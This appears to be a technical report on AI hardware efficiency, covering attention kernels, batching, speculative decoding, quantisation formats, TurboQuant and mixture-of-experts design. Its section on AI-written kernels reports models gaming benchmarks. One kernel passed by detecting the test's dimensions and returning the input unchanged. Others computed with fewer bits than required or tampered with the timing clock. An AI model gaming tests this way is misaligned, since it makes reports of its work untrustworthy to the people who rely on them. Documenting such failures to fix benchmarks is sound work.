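The latest version is for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU. The B200's stated peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s is more than twice the H100's, but each section of the chip still calculates 16 exponentials per clock cycle, as on the H100. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that for a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles. If the chip did one after the other, its tensor cores would be idle half the time.

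FlashAttention-4 therefore works on two tiles at once, multiplying matrices for one while it calculates exponentials for the other. It also calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on other circuits, and it skips most of the rescaling in step 3 by waiting until the maximum has risen substantially. It reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a popular language for writing kernels.

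Older kernels leave much of a new chip's computing capacity unused. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads* measured FlashAttention-2, an older kernel, at 401 TFLOP/s, or 18% of the chip's peak, on a B200 GPU with 4,096 tokens.

*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a kernel written in Nvidia's newer CuTile language reached 1,007 in the same test, but that identical code ran at about half the speed of FlashAttention-2 on a workstation GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. Some H100 kernels cannot run on Blackwell at all, because it lacks the H100's matrix instructions. A company that buys new chips therefore gets their full speed only after someone rewrites the kernels.

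The 71% is also a best case. It applies to the forward pass on long texts, with every token attending to every other. Language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, measured FlashAttention-4 on both kinds. For causal attention, their results come to these shares of the B200's peak:

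| Tokens per text | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32% | 22% |
| 4,096 | 55% | 44% |
| 8,192 | 61% | 52% |
| 32,768 | 67% | 60% |

The figures for the backward pass count recalculated scores as work. Without them, a fifth of the arithmetic drops out, and 60% becomes 48%.

Stashuk and colleagues' own kernel is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, though 1.5% slower in the causal forward pass. Its highest speed is 1,787 TFLOP/s, or 79% of the peak. Some of the speed comes from computing exponentials less accurately, and the error in one of the results that training uses is up to six times as large. Lower precision speeds up attention less than it speeds up arithmetic. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that 4-bit attention is at most 1.3 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on a B200, because the exponentials take as long as before.

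In one profile of Stashuk and colleagues' forward kernel, run on a GPU limited to 750 watts, the tensor cores were active for 96% of the clock cycles. Removing every idle cycle would have made the kernel only 3.7% faster. In a separate benchmark at the same limit, it averaged about 1,128 TFLOP/s, half the stated peak. At 1,000 watts it averaged 1,705. The 750-watt and 1,000-watt benchmarks differ, but FlashAttention-4 was also about a third slower at the lower limit. The likely reason is that the chip lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit. The tensor cores can then be busy almost all the time and still reach only half their stated peak. To go faster, the owner would need more power or less arithmetic per token.

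### Whole-model kernels

Fusion can extend beyond attention to a whole model. In May 2025 Stanford's Hazy Research group combined all the steps of Llama-1B, a very small model, into one kernel. The GPU starts a single program per token and can load the weights for the next step while it finishes the current one. For a single user on an H100, the kernel used 78% of the memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, which used at most 50%.

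The gain can be much smaller for larger models. In *Learning to Formulate*, Ding and Shang (2026) had an AI system write code for complete layers of Qwen3-8B on Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop chip. The code ran 1.075 times as fast as SGLang. A larger model spends more time on each kernel, so the gaps between kernels make up a smaller share of the total time.

### Batching and speculative decoding

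Batching, or serving several users together, increases total output but slows the response to each user. In an eight-TPU example from How To Scale Your Model, sixteen users served together would each receive about 49 tokens per second, compared with 201 for a user served alone.

Simple batching wastes capacity because answers differ in length. If one user's answer takes 50 tokens and another's takes 1,000, the first user's place stays empty until the second answer is complete. With continuous batching, the server checks after every token and gives free places to waiting requests. The server also needs memory for each user's KV cache. Early servers reserved enough for the longest possible answer, and most of that memory went unused. vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as the text grows. Its developers, Kwon, Li and colleagues, reported in 2023 that it produced two to four times as many tokens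 as FasterTransformer and Orca, the leading systems of the time, with the same delay. Orca already had continuous batching, so the gain over Orca came from better use of memory.

Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each reading of the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. The rule for rejecting tokens ensures that answers follow the same probabilities as the large model's own. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts g tokens at a time, the expected number of tokens per pass is

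(1 − aᵍ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this comes to 3.36. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the four drafts add 20% to the time of each pass, so decoding is 3.36 ÷ 1.2 = 2.8 times as fast. In 2023, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias of Google measured speed-ups of two to three times over Google's standard software for the same model, T5-XXL.

Speculative decoding and batching both use the chip's idle arithmetic capacity, so using more of it for one leaves less for the other. An H100 must process about 295 tokens per pass before arithmetic limits its matrix multiplications. Checking five tokens for one user therefore adds almost no time, but checking five for each of 60 users brings the total to 300, and beyond that point rejected drafts take up time the chip could have spent on other requests.

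### Overlapping communication with computation

When several chips share a layer, each has to send its partial results to the others. If the calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the exchange takes 4, doing them in sequence takes 14. A kernel can instead send each tile of the result as soon as it is ready, while the chip calculates the next one. With perfect overlap, the layer takes 10 milliseconds and runs 1.4 times as fast. Overlap can at most double the speed, and software cannot fully hide an exchange that takes longer than the calculation. In that case, the owner needs faster links or a way of dividing the model that sends less data.

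ByteDance's Flux (2024) fuses the exchange into the matrix multiplication in this way. On 128 GPUs, it trained models up to 1.24 times as fast as Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software.

The gains in these examples do not multiply, because several of the techniques fill the same idle time. A server with enough users to keep its tensor cores busy gains little from speculative decoding, and its kernels run long enough that launch delays matter less.

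### Kernels written by AI

Few engineers can write a kernel like FlashAttention-4, and every new chip needs new kernels. AI systems could relieve this shortage. The best evidence from a working fleet comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. Google reported in May 2025 that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would be equivalent to 7,000 accelerators in a fleet of a million.

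AlphaEvolve also made a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only about 5% of that time. A 1% saving is still valuable at Google's scale.

Most other evidence comes from benchmarks. KernelBench contains 250 problems, ranging from single operations to complete models, and scores AI-written kernels by their speed relative to PyTorch, the standard library for building models. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in the usual scoring. PyTorch ran 32-bit operations without tensor cores, though one line of code turns them on. The test inputs were also all positive numbers below 1, so a kernel could pass without doing the computation. When asked for a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote one that recognised the test's dimensions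 and returned the input unchanged, which scored as a 374-fold speed-up.

With both faults corrected, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, which was still the best of seven models. Most of the fall came from PyTorch's faster baseline. The kernels can still be useful, because an engineer would keep only the faster ones. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations and 65% of the short chains, but only 32% of the complete models. Over a quarter of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch. The models had five attempts at each problem but could not test and revise their code, and doing so would probably have helped.

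Systems that can revise their code also find more ways to cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of the kernels an AI agent submitted. The most common trick was to calculate with fewer bits than the problem required. Other kernels interfered with the clock that timed them.

A fixed limit is a better yardstick than a software baseline, which gets faster whenever somebody improves it. CANN Bench, the source of Huawei's figures above, uses both. It calculates the shortest time the hardware allows, assuming that every unit runs at full speed and all of them overlap perfectly, and scores a kernel as follows:

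score = (baseline − limit) ÷ ((kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit))

If the baseline takes 10 microseconds, the limit is 4 and the new kernel takes 6, the score is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Gao and colleagues have not published scores for any AI system, so we don't yet know how far AI-written kernels are from Huawei's limits.

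How much faster software can make a training run depends on how efficient its code already is. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model, and the best speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This is strong evidence that the models have become better at optimising code, but such a large gain is possible because the original code is slow. A large training run that already uses 40% of its chips' peak cannot become 52 times as fast through better kernels, since it would need more than 20 times the peak.

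### How much room is left

AI companies publish few figures for utilisation. Microsoft's *The yield imperative* lists utilisation as one of three factors that determine the useful output of AI infrastructure, but gives no number. The best-documented training runs date from 2024. Meta reported 38 to 43% utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, and ByteDance reported 55% for a model with 175 billion weights on 12,288 GPUs.

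For serving, utilisation can be estimated from figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in early 2025. Its model used 37 billion weights per token, or 74 billion FLOP. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and produced about 14,800 tokens per second in decode. That comes to

14,800 ÷ 8 × 74 billion ≈ 137 TFLOP/s per GPU

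or about 7% of the 8-bit peak. In prefill, a server handled about 73,700 tokens per second, but 56% of DeepSeek's input tokens were already in a stored cache. The remaining 32,000 or so come to about 15% of the peak. Both estimates leave out the arithmetic in attention, which might double the figure for decode.

| Work | Utilisation | Gain from reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Meta | 38–43% | 1.9–2.1 times |
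| Training, ByteDance | 55% | 1.4 times |
| Prefill, DeepSeek | about 15% | about 5 times |
| Decode, DeepSeek | about 7% | Out of reach while memory is the limit |

An H100 reaches 80% of its peak only on large matrix multiplications, so a complete training run will achieve less. Causal attention reaches barely half of the B200's peak on texts of 8,192 tokens, and chips always spend some time waiting for data from one another. If 60% is a realistic target, a training run like Meta's could become about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Prefill seems to have more room for improvement, though DeepSeek's model is unusually hard to serve because its weights are spread over many chips.

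Larger gains may also require changes to the chip's design, which can't be made to chips already installed. In a simulation of a small open-source GPU, Ding and Shang found that better software alone cut the running time of a language model to 93% of the original in the worst case. When they also changed the chip's design without increasing its area, the running time fell to 43%.

Even doubling utilisation would be a one-off gain. New chips double 8-bit computing capacity about every nine months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold yearly growth.

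## Quantisation: using fewer bits per number

Quantisation reduces a chip's work by using fewer bits to store a model's numbers or compute with them. Developers long used 16 bits for each weight, but many now serve their models with 8 or 4.

### Scale, rounding and clipping

A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, so a program has to fit the model's numbers to a short list. With the whole numbers from −7 to 7, it calculates

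q = clip(round(x ÷ s), −7, 7)

Here x is the original number, s is the scale and q is the code. Clipping replaces anything beyond ±7 with the nearer end of the range. To use the number later, the chip multiplies the code by the scale, so x becomes s × q. The scale is usually the largest absolute value in the list divided by 7, which avoids clipping.

The table shows what happens to eight numbers, one of which is an outlier:

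| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | −0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 7.00 | 0.09 |
| Scale 1.0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Scale 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Scale 0.1 for the first four, 1.0 for the rest | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A scale of 1.0 preserves the outlier but rounds five of the seven small numbers to zero, while a scale of 0.1 preserves the small numbers but clips the outlier to a tenth of its value. If each block of four numbers has its own scale, the outlier reduces accuracy only in its own block. Smaller blocks reduce the number of values affected, but they require more scales, which take up memory.

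Another remedy is to mix the numbers before rounding them. A Hadamard transform replaces a block of numbers with scaled sums and differences of its members, and the program can reverse it later. If a block contains one 7 and fifteen zeros, the transform turns every number into 1.75 or −1.75, which makes the block much easier to round.

### 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats

Most number formats used in AI are floating-point, which means they divide their bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the number's scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's Blackwell chips has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

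Four-bit numbers can take so few values that they are usable only with a separate scale for each small block. MXFP4, an open standard, gives each block of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per number. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16, for an average of 4.5 bits. It also uses one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, which adds a negligible amount to the average.

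The two formats also differ in which scales they allow. MXFP4 allows only powers of two. If the largest number in a block is 6.8, the ideal scale is 6.8 ÷ 6 = 1.13, but MXFP4 has to round it up to 2. Dividing 6.8 by 2 gives 3.4, which rounds to 3, and the chip reads it back as 3 × 2 = 6. With this scale, the block never uses the values ±4 and ±6. NVFP4 can store a scale of 1.125, so the chip reads the same number back as 6.75.

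*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, gives the arithmetic speeds of two Blackwell versions, the GB200 and the GB300. The memory column is for a model with 70 billion weights.

| Format | Bits per number, with scales | Memory for weights | Speed against BF16, GB200 | Speed against BF16, GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 140 GB | 1× | 1× |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 72 GB | 2× | 2× |
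| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 37 GB | 4× | 6× |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 39 GB | 4× | 6× |

### Storage, memory traffic and arithmetic

A quantised model takes less memory, so it fits on fewer chips or leaves more room for users' KV caches. The chip also moves fewer bytes each time it reads the weights. Existing accelerators can provide both savings, because a kernel can read 4-bit weights and expand them to 16 bits on the processor before multiplying.

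Faster arithmetic requires circuits that multiply the short numbers directly. The H100 and H200 have them for 8-bit numbers but not for 4-bit ones, so getting the speedup at 4 bits requires buying new hardware, either Blackwell or later chips.

Suppose an H200, with 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, runs the model with 70 billion weights for one user. Reading the weights limits its speed to

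4,800 ÷ 140 ≈ 34 tokens per second at 16 bits

4,800 ÷ 39.4 ≈ 122 tokens per second at 4.5 bits

These ceilings leave out cache reads, launch delays and the time to expand the weights. The lack of 4-bit circuits hardly matters here, because even with 16-bit arithmetic the calculations for one token take only 0.14 milliseconds, while reading the smaller weights takes 8.2 milliseconds.

With 16-bit weights, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when about 206 users share them. With 4.5-bit weights, this happens at about 58 users. Beyond 206 users, the matrix multiplications are compute-bound in both cases, so smaller weights no longer speed them up. Speeding them up then requires faster circuits, as does speeding up the reading of a long prompt, which is also compute-bound.

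Chip specifications advertise short formats by their arithmetic speed, but quantisation also speeds up memory-bound work by reducing the bytes moved. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues measured this on an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B, whose 16-bit cache takes 131,072 bytes per token of text. At full bandwidth, the chip would need 0.039 microseconds to read that much. Each token already in the cache added 0.044 microseconds to the time for generating a new one, so almost all of the added time was memory traffic. With an 8-bit cache, the added time fell to 0.024 microseconds, or 54% of the original.

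The 8-bit cache added a fixed delay of 0.14 milliseconds, so it was faster only for texts of more than about 7,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the measurements imply 8.9 milliseconds per new token instead of 10.8. In a test with eight simultaneous requests of about 20,000 tokens each, total output rose by 15%.

Using fewer bits per number does not guarantee this gain. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, some layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. An 8-bit cache initially reduced the model's cost per cached token by only 4%. The reduction rose to 29% after Kübler and colleagues tuned the kernels and left those short-range layers at 16 bits.

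### Quantising after training

The method that takes the least computation is to quantise a model that is already trained. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value often works at 8 bits but reduces accuracy more at 4. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2022, rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the rest to compensate for the error. It needs only a small sample of text and took about four GPU-hours for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights.

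Frantar and colleagues measured how much quantisation degraded the model using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OPT-175B scored 8.34 at 16 bits, 10.54 with simple rounding to 4 bits, and 8.37 with GPTQ at 4 bits. With GPTQ at 3 bits, it scored 8.68 and generated text on A100s about 3.25 times as fast as it did at 16 bits. The A100s still did the multiplications at 16 bits, so the speedup came from smaller weights, not faster arithmetic.

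Newer models may be harder to compress. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that quantising after training does more harm to models trained on more text. In the paper's formula, the increase in loss, the error that training tries to minimise, grows with the number of training tokens and falls with the number of weights and the bits kept for each. The formula implies that extra training text eventually makes the final product worse if the developer quantises the model in this way. OPT-175B was trained on fewer than three tokens per weight, while Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per weight. GPTQ's near-perfect result on OPT is therefore weak evidence about current models.

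Average scores can also hide losses in particular languages. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues tested quantised multilingual models in 2024 and found that performance fell most in languages written in non-Latin scripts. Automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7% in Japanese, whereas human judges who read answers to realistic prompts reported a drop of 16%. Models are trained on far less text in many other languages than in Japanese, so losses there could be larger. An operator who serves such languages would need to test them separately.

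### Training with quantisation in view

Developers can also quantise during training, so that the model adapts to the rounding. The program makes its predictions with rounded weights but applies the corrections to a more precise copy, because a typical correction is too small to move a 4-bit weight to its next value. The developer discards the precise copy at the end. OpenAI used this method in the last stages of training gpt-oss-120b and released most of the model's weights in MXFP4, which lets all 117 billion weights fit on one 80 GB GPU.

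Quantising a finished model makes it cheaper to run but does not speed up training. To speed up training, the chip has to do the training arithmetic in fewer bits. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for training its V3 model in 8 bits. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with the same model trained in 8 bits.

Training diverged when Nvidia used 4 bits for every linear layer, the layers that multiply by a matrix of weights. The working method has four parts:

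- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the model, stay at 16 bits.
- A Hadamard transform spreads out outliers before the calculation that determines how to change the weights.
- Weights share scales in squares of 16 by 16. Training uses each matrix in one direction to predict and in the other to correct, and square blocks give the same rounded weights both ways.
- The corrections round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero.

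When Nvidia removed any one of these parts, the loss got worse. Training stayed stable with fewer layers at 16 bits, but the loss was slightly higher. Attention and several smaller steps also stay at higher precision, and the precise copy of the weights uses 32 bits. NVFP4 training therefore saves arithmetic and memory traffic, but it only slightly reduces the memory that training occupies.

The loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit run for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. Average test scores were close:

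| Tests | 8-bit training | NVFP4 training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

Coding performance fell by almost three points. Nvidia suspects this is noise because one of the two coding scores fell at the last checkpoint. The gains elsewhere may also be partly noise. The multilingual average doesn't show how well the model handled rare languages.

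The report doesn't measure how much faster the training was. Suppose linear layers take three-quarters of the time in the 8-bit run, and 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit, as it is on the GB200. With the sensitive layers at 16 bits, the run would be only about 1.3 times as fast as the 8-bit run. If those layers could use 8 bits, which Nvidia suggests as an option, it would be about 1.5 times as fast.

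The choice of number format can affect computing time as much as the choice of chip. Nvidia found that an 8-billion-weight model needed 36% more training text with MXFP4 than with NVFP4 to reach the same loss. On the GB200, where both formats run at the same speed, that means 36% more computing time.

Later work has narrowed the remaining gap in loss between this method and 16-bit training, though on smaller models. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion weights and added a further correction to Nvidia's method. In one comparison, this reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59%. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026), which compared several methods, limits its conclusions to medium-sized models. It remains open whether those conclusions hold for the largest training runs, where a 1% gap could waste a lot of computing.

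### TurboQuant and the KV cache

The KV cache is harder to quantise than the weights because the server has to compress each token's keys and values as the model produces them, without studying them first. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a random rotation, which mixes the numbers in a key or value much as a Hadamard transform does. Whatever the original numbers were, the rotated ones follow nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. TurboQuant can therefore round them to values calculated once in advance, and needs no scale for each small block.

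Rounding in this way slightly distorts attention by making the scores too low on average. One version of TurboQuant uses one bit per number to correct this. Each bit stores the sign of a random projection of the rounding error, which is enough to make the scores correct on average.

Zandieh and colleagues tested the method on LongBench, a set of tasks on long texts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.06 with a 16-bit cache, the same at 3.5 bits, and 49.44 at 2.5. (The 2.5-bit setting gives 32 of every 128 numbers 3 bits and the others 2, which actually averages 2.25.)

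Google publicised the work on 24 March 2026 in a post by Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), also titled *TurboQuant*. They wrote that the method shrinks the cache at least sixfold and that 3 bits cause no loss of accuracy, but going from 16 bits to 3 shrinks it only 5.3-fold. They also reported that H100s calculated attention scores eight times as fast with 4-bit keys as with 32-bit keys, which take up eight times as much memory. Serving software normally uses 16 or 8 bits. Compared with those, reducing memory traffic would make this step at most four times or twice as fast, respectively.

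An independent test on larger models was much less favourable. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques compared it with the 8-bit cache in vLLM on four models, from 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights, and included long reasoning tasks. The 8-bit cache doubled capacity and kept over 98% of the 16-bit accuracy in reasoning. TurboQuant at 4 bits raised capacity by up to 3.4 times and typically lost one to four points. With 3-bit keys, a reasoning model with 30 billion weights lost about 20 points on hard mathematics and coding tests, and the largest model lost up to 8.

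Long reasoning is a severe test because the model writes tens of thousands of tokens and reads its compressed notes for each one. A small error can change a token, and every later token builds on that change. LongBench mostly requires short answers, which may be why Zandieh and colleagues found so little damage.

TurboQuant was also slower, with total output falling to between 66 and 80% of what the same servers produced with a 16-bit cache. The chip had fewer bytes to read, but the kernel has to convert the compressed numbers back to 16 bits before calculating attention, and this took more time than the smaller reads saved. The 8-bit cache avoids this step because the H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers directly.

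Compression still helps when memory capacity is the limit. Kurtić and colleagues sent a burst of requests to Llama-3.3-70B on four H100s. With a 16-bit cache, memory ran out, and the slowest 1% of users waited about 17 seconds or more for their first token. TurboQuant reduced this wait to under 3.5 seconds, and the 8-bit cache reduced it to about 1.3 seconds. AMD rewrote the kernels for its own GPUs and reports that TurboQuant then improves output for agents on long, multi-turn tasks.

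The H100's 8-bit circuits lose precision when they add up very long rows of products. Kübler and colleagues asked a model to find one fact in a text of 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 91% with a 16-bit cache to 13% with an 8-bit one. A change to the kernel restored accuracy to 89% but slowed prompt reading for some models. Nvidia fixed the fault in the B200's circuits.

### The fall in memory shares

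Investors reacted to Google's post as if the need for memory might shrink. On 26 March, SK Hynix closed more than 6% lower and Samsung 4.7% lower, while Micron was down 7.2% and SanDisk 10.1% during trading in the US, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*. Seagate, which mainly makes hard disks, was down 8.3%.

TurboQuant can explain only part of the fall in memory-chip shares. Zandieh and colleagues had published the method eleven months earlier. Stocktwits' *Memory Chip Stocks Retreat Amid Google's TurboQuant Threat, Broader Tech Selloff* noted that Micron's shares were already falling after its earnings report, and an analyst quoted by Quartz attributed the drop largely to investors taking profits after a long rise. Analysts in South China Morning Post's *Google’s TurboQuant AI advance dents memory-chip stocks* (2026) recommended buying the shares.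 The fall didn't last. In June, a headline in Morningstar's *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff* said Micron had grown by $1 trillion that year, though its shares fell another 13% that day.

The technical case for the sell-off was weak too. TurboQuant compresses neither the weights nor the data that training keeps in memory. An operator with an 8-bit cache could fit at most about 1.7 times as much text by switching to 4-bit TurboQuant, but its output would be slower.

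TurboQuant also wasn't clearly better than older methods. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026) reran its accuracy experiments with the original code and found that EDEN, an earlier method, was more accurate. *VQ-bench* (2026) compared 14 methods on data for search engines and also ranked EDEN as one of the two most consistent. *TurboQuant* (2026), from The Kaitchup, a newsletter for practitioners, counts well over 100 published methods for compressing the cache, few of which have reached serving software. Writing fast kernels for these methods seems to be a larger obstacle than inventing them.

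### How many bits are left

Zandieh and colleagues also proved that, with b bits per number, no method can guarantee an average squared rounding error below 1 ÷ 4ᵇ of the vector's squared length. At 3 bits this limit is about 0.016, and TurboQuant's error is 0.03. A perfect method would need about 2.5 bits to match that error, so better rounding could save at most half a bit per number. The proof covers the hardest possible vectors, so a method that exploits regular patterns in real caches might do better.

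For weights, the limit depends on how much a model can still learn with fewer bits. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its number of weights and the amount of training text. Kumar and colleagues extend them by treating low precision as a loss of weights:

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ γ))

N is the number of weights, P is the bits per weight, and γ is a constant that researchers estimate from training runs. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a formula with the same general shape, in which each extra bit helps less than the last, and counts the bits used to store the scales. Kumar and colleagues checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion weights, so the formula is only a rough guide for models a hundred times larger.

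With γ = 2.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a developer who wants the equivalent of 70 billion 16-bit weights would need:

| Bits per weight | Weights needed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| 8 | 73 billion | 73 GB |
| 4 | 88 billion | 44 GB |
| 2 | 127 billion | 32 GB |
| 1 | 212 billion | 26 GB |

A larger model with fewer bits per number can therefore make better use of memory, and Kumar and colleagues suggest the same may be true of training computation. But in this example, going from 16 bits to 4 saves 96 GB, while going from 4 to 1 saves only about 17 GB and requires 2.4 times as many operations per token.

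## Alternative architectures: less computation and memory per token

Quantisation shrinks each number a model uses. A different architecture, or model design, can reduce how many numbers the chip must store, read and multiply for each token.

### What a standard transformer costs

Each layer of a transformer combines attention with a feed-forward network, which usually holds most of the weights and processes each token separately. Two formulas cover most of the arithmetic per token:

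FLOP for the weights = 2 × active weights

FLOP for attention = 4 × layers × query heads × head size × earlier tokens

Active weights are the weights the model uses for a given token, which in a standard transformer are all of them. Head size is how many numbers each query, key or value contains. Every token attends to all the earlier ones, so the attention arithmetic for a whole text grows with the square of its length.

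Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 64 query heads, and 8 key-value heads of size 128. The weights take 140 billion FLOP per token. Attention takes 2.6 million FLOP for each earlier token, so it overtakes the weights at about 53,000 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, the KV cache takes

2 × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

or about 0.33 MB. A text of 131,072 tokens needs 43 GB. All users share each reading of the 140 GB of weights, but each has a separate cache, so with four such users the chips read more cache than weights at every step.

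At 4,096 tokens, attention adds 8% to the arithmetic and the cache takes up 1.3 GB. A form of attention that needs less computation and memory can therefore save little of either on short texts.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and picks the best few, and the layer combines their outputs. MiniMax's *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8. Only 9.8 billion of M2's 229.9 billion weights are active for each token, so computing with them takes about 20 billion FLOP, instead of 460 billion if all were active. The largest open models use an even smaller share of their weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot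 AI, uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion.

The chips still have to hold all the weights, because the next token may need any expert. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 GB, the memory of 18 H100s, not counting users' caches.

A mixture-of-experts design reduces memory traffic only when the chips process few tokens together. If each token chose 8 of 256 experts at random, one token would use 3% of the experts, 32 tokens would use 64%, and 100 tokens would use 96%. With 100 tokens, the chips would read almost all the weights, but each expert would process only about three tokens. At 16-bit precision, an H100 needs about 295 tokens per expert before arithmetic, rather than memory traffic, limits its speed. That requires a batch of roughly 9,400 tokens. This helps explain why DeepSeek used only about 7% of its chips' peak computing speed when generating text in early 2025.

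Mixture of experts also adds traffic between chips. Each chip holds some of the experts, so a token's data has to travel to the chips with its experts and the results have to come back. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates how fast the links must be. If a token is a list of h numbers and an expert's inner layer has d, the expert does 6 × h × d FLOP for the token. Sending the numbers out at 8 bits each and back at 16 moves 3 × h bytes. That is 2 × d FLOP per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed of about 1,980 TFLOP/s would therefore need links of about 320 GB per second. By Patel's rough figures, links between neighbouring chips are about three times that fast, but links between racks are only a third as fast.

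DeepSeek's measurements showed that the data exchange takes less time than the arithmetic, so software can do both at once without the exchange adding time. The company's fused kernel processes the experts in small groups, computing one group while the data for the next arrive. In general use, it runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions. It also keeps the arithmetic units, memory and links busy at once, and DeepSeek found that the chips' power limit then restricts their speed.

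An operator cares less about whether a mixture of experts is as good as a standard model with the same number of weights than about how good it is for its cost. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares a model that has 125 billion weights, 6 billion of them active, with a predecessor that has 397 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. The new model scored higher on 8 of 14 tests and at most 2.6 points lower on the others, with about a ninth of the training arithmetic. It also uses a new form of attention and a new training method, so fewer active weights account for only part of the saving.

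The same model keeps another 51 billion weights in lookup tables in the server's ordinary memory. The last few tokens determine which rows the model needs, so the server can fetch them before it runs the layer that uses them. This saves HBM, although ordinary memory is scarce too.

### Shared and compressed keys and values

The original transformer gave every query head its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set, as in the 70-billion-weight example, where 8 key-value heads serve 64 query heads. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, and the model recalculates the keys and values of all its heads from that list. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives its length as 576 numbers in two of Moonshot's models. In the example model,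 the three designs would need:

| Design | Numbers per layer and token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate key-value heads | 16,384 | 344 GB |
| 8 shared key-value heads | 2,048 | 43 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 12 GB |

Latent attention takes more arithmetic, but decode usually has arithmetic capacity to spare.

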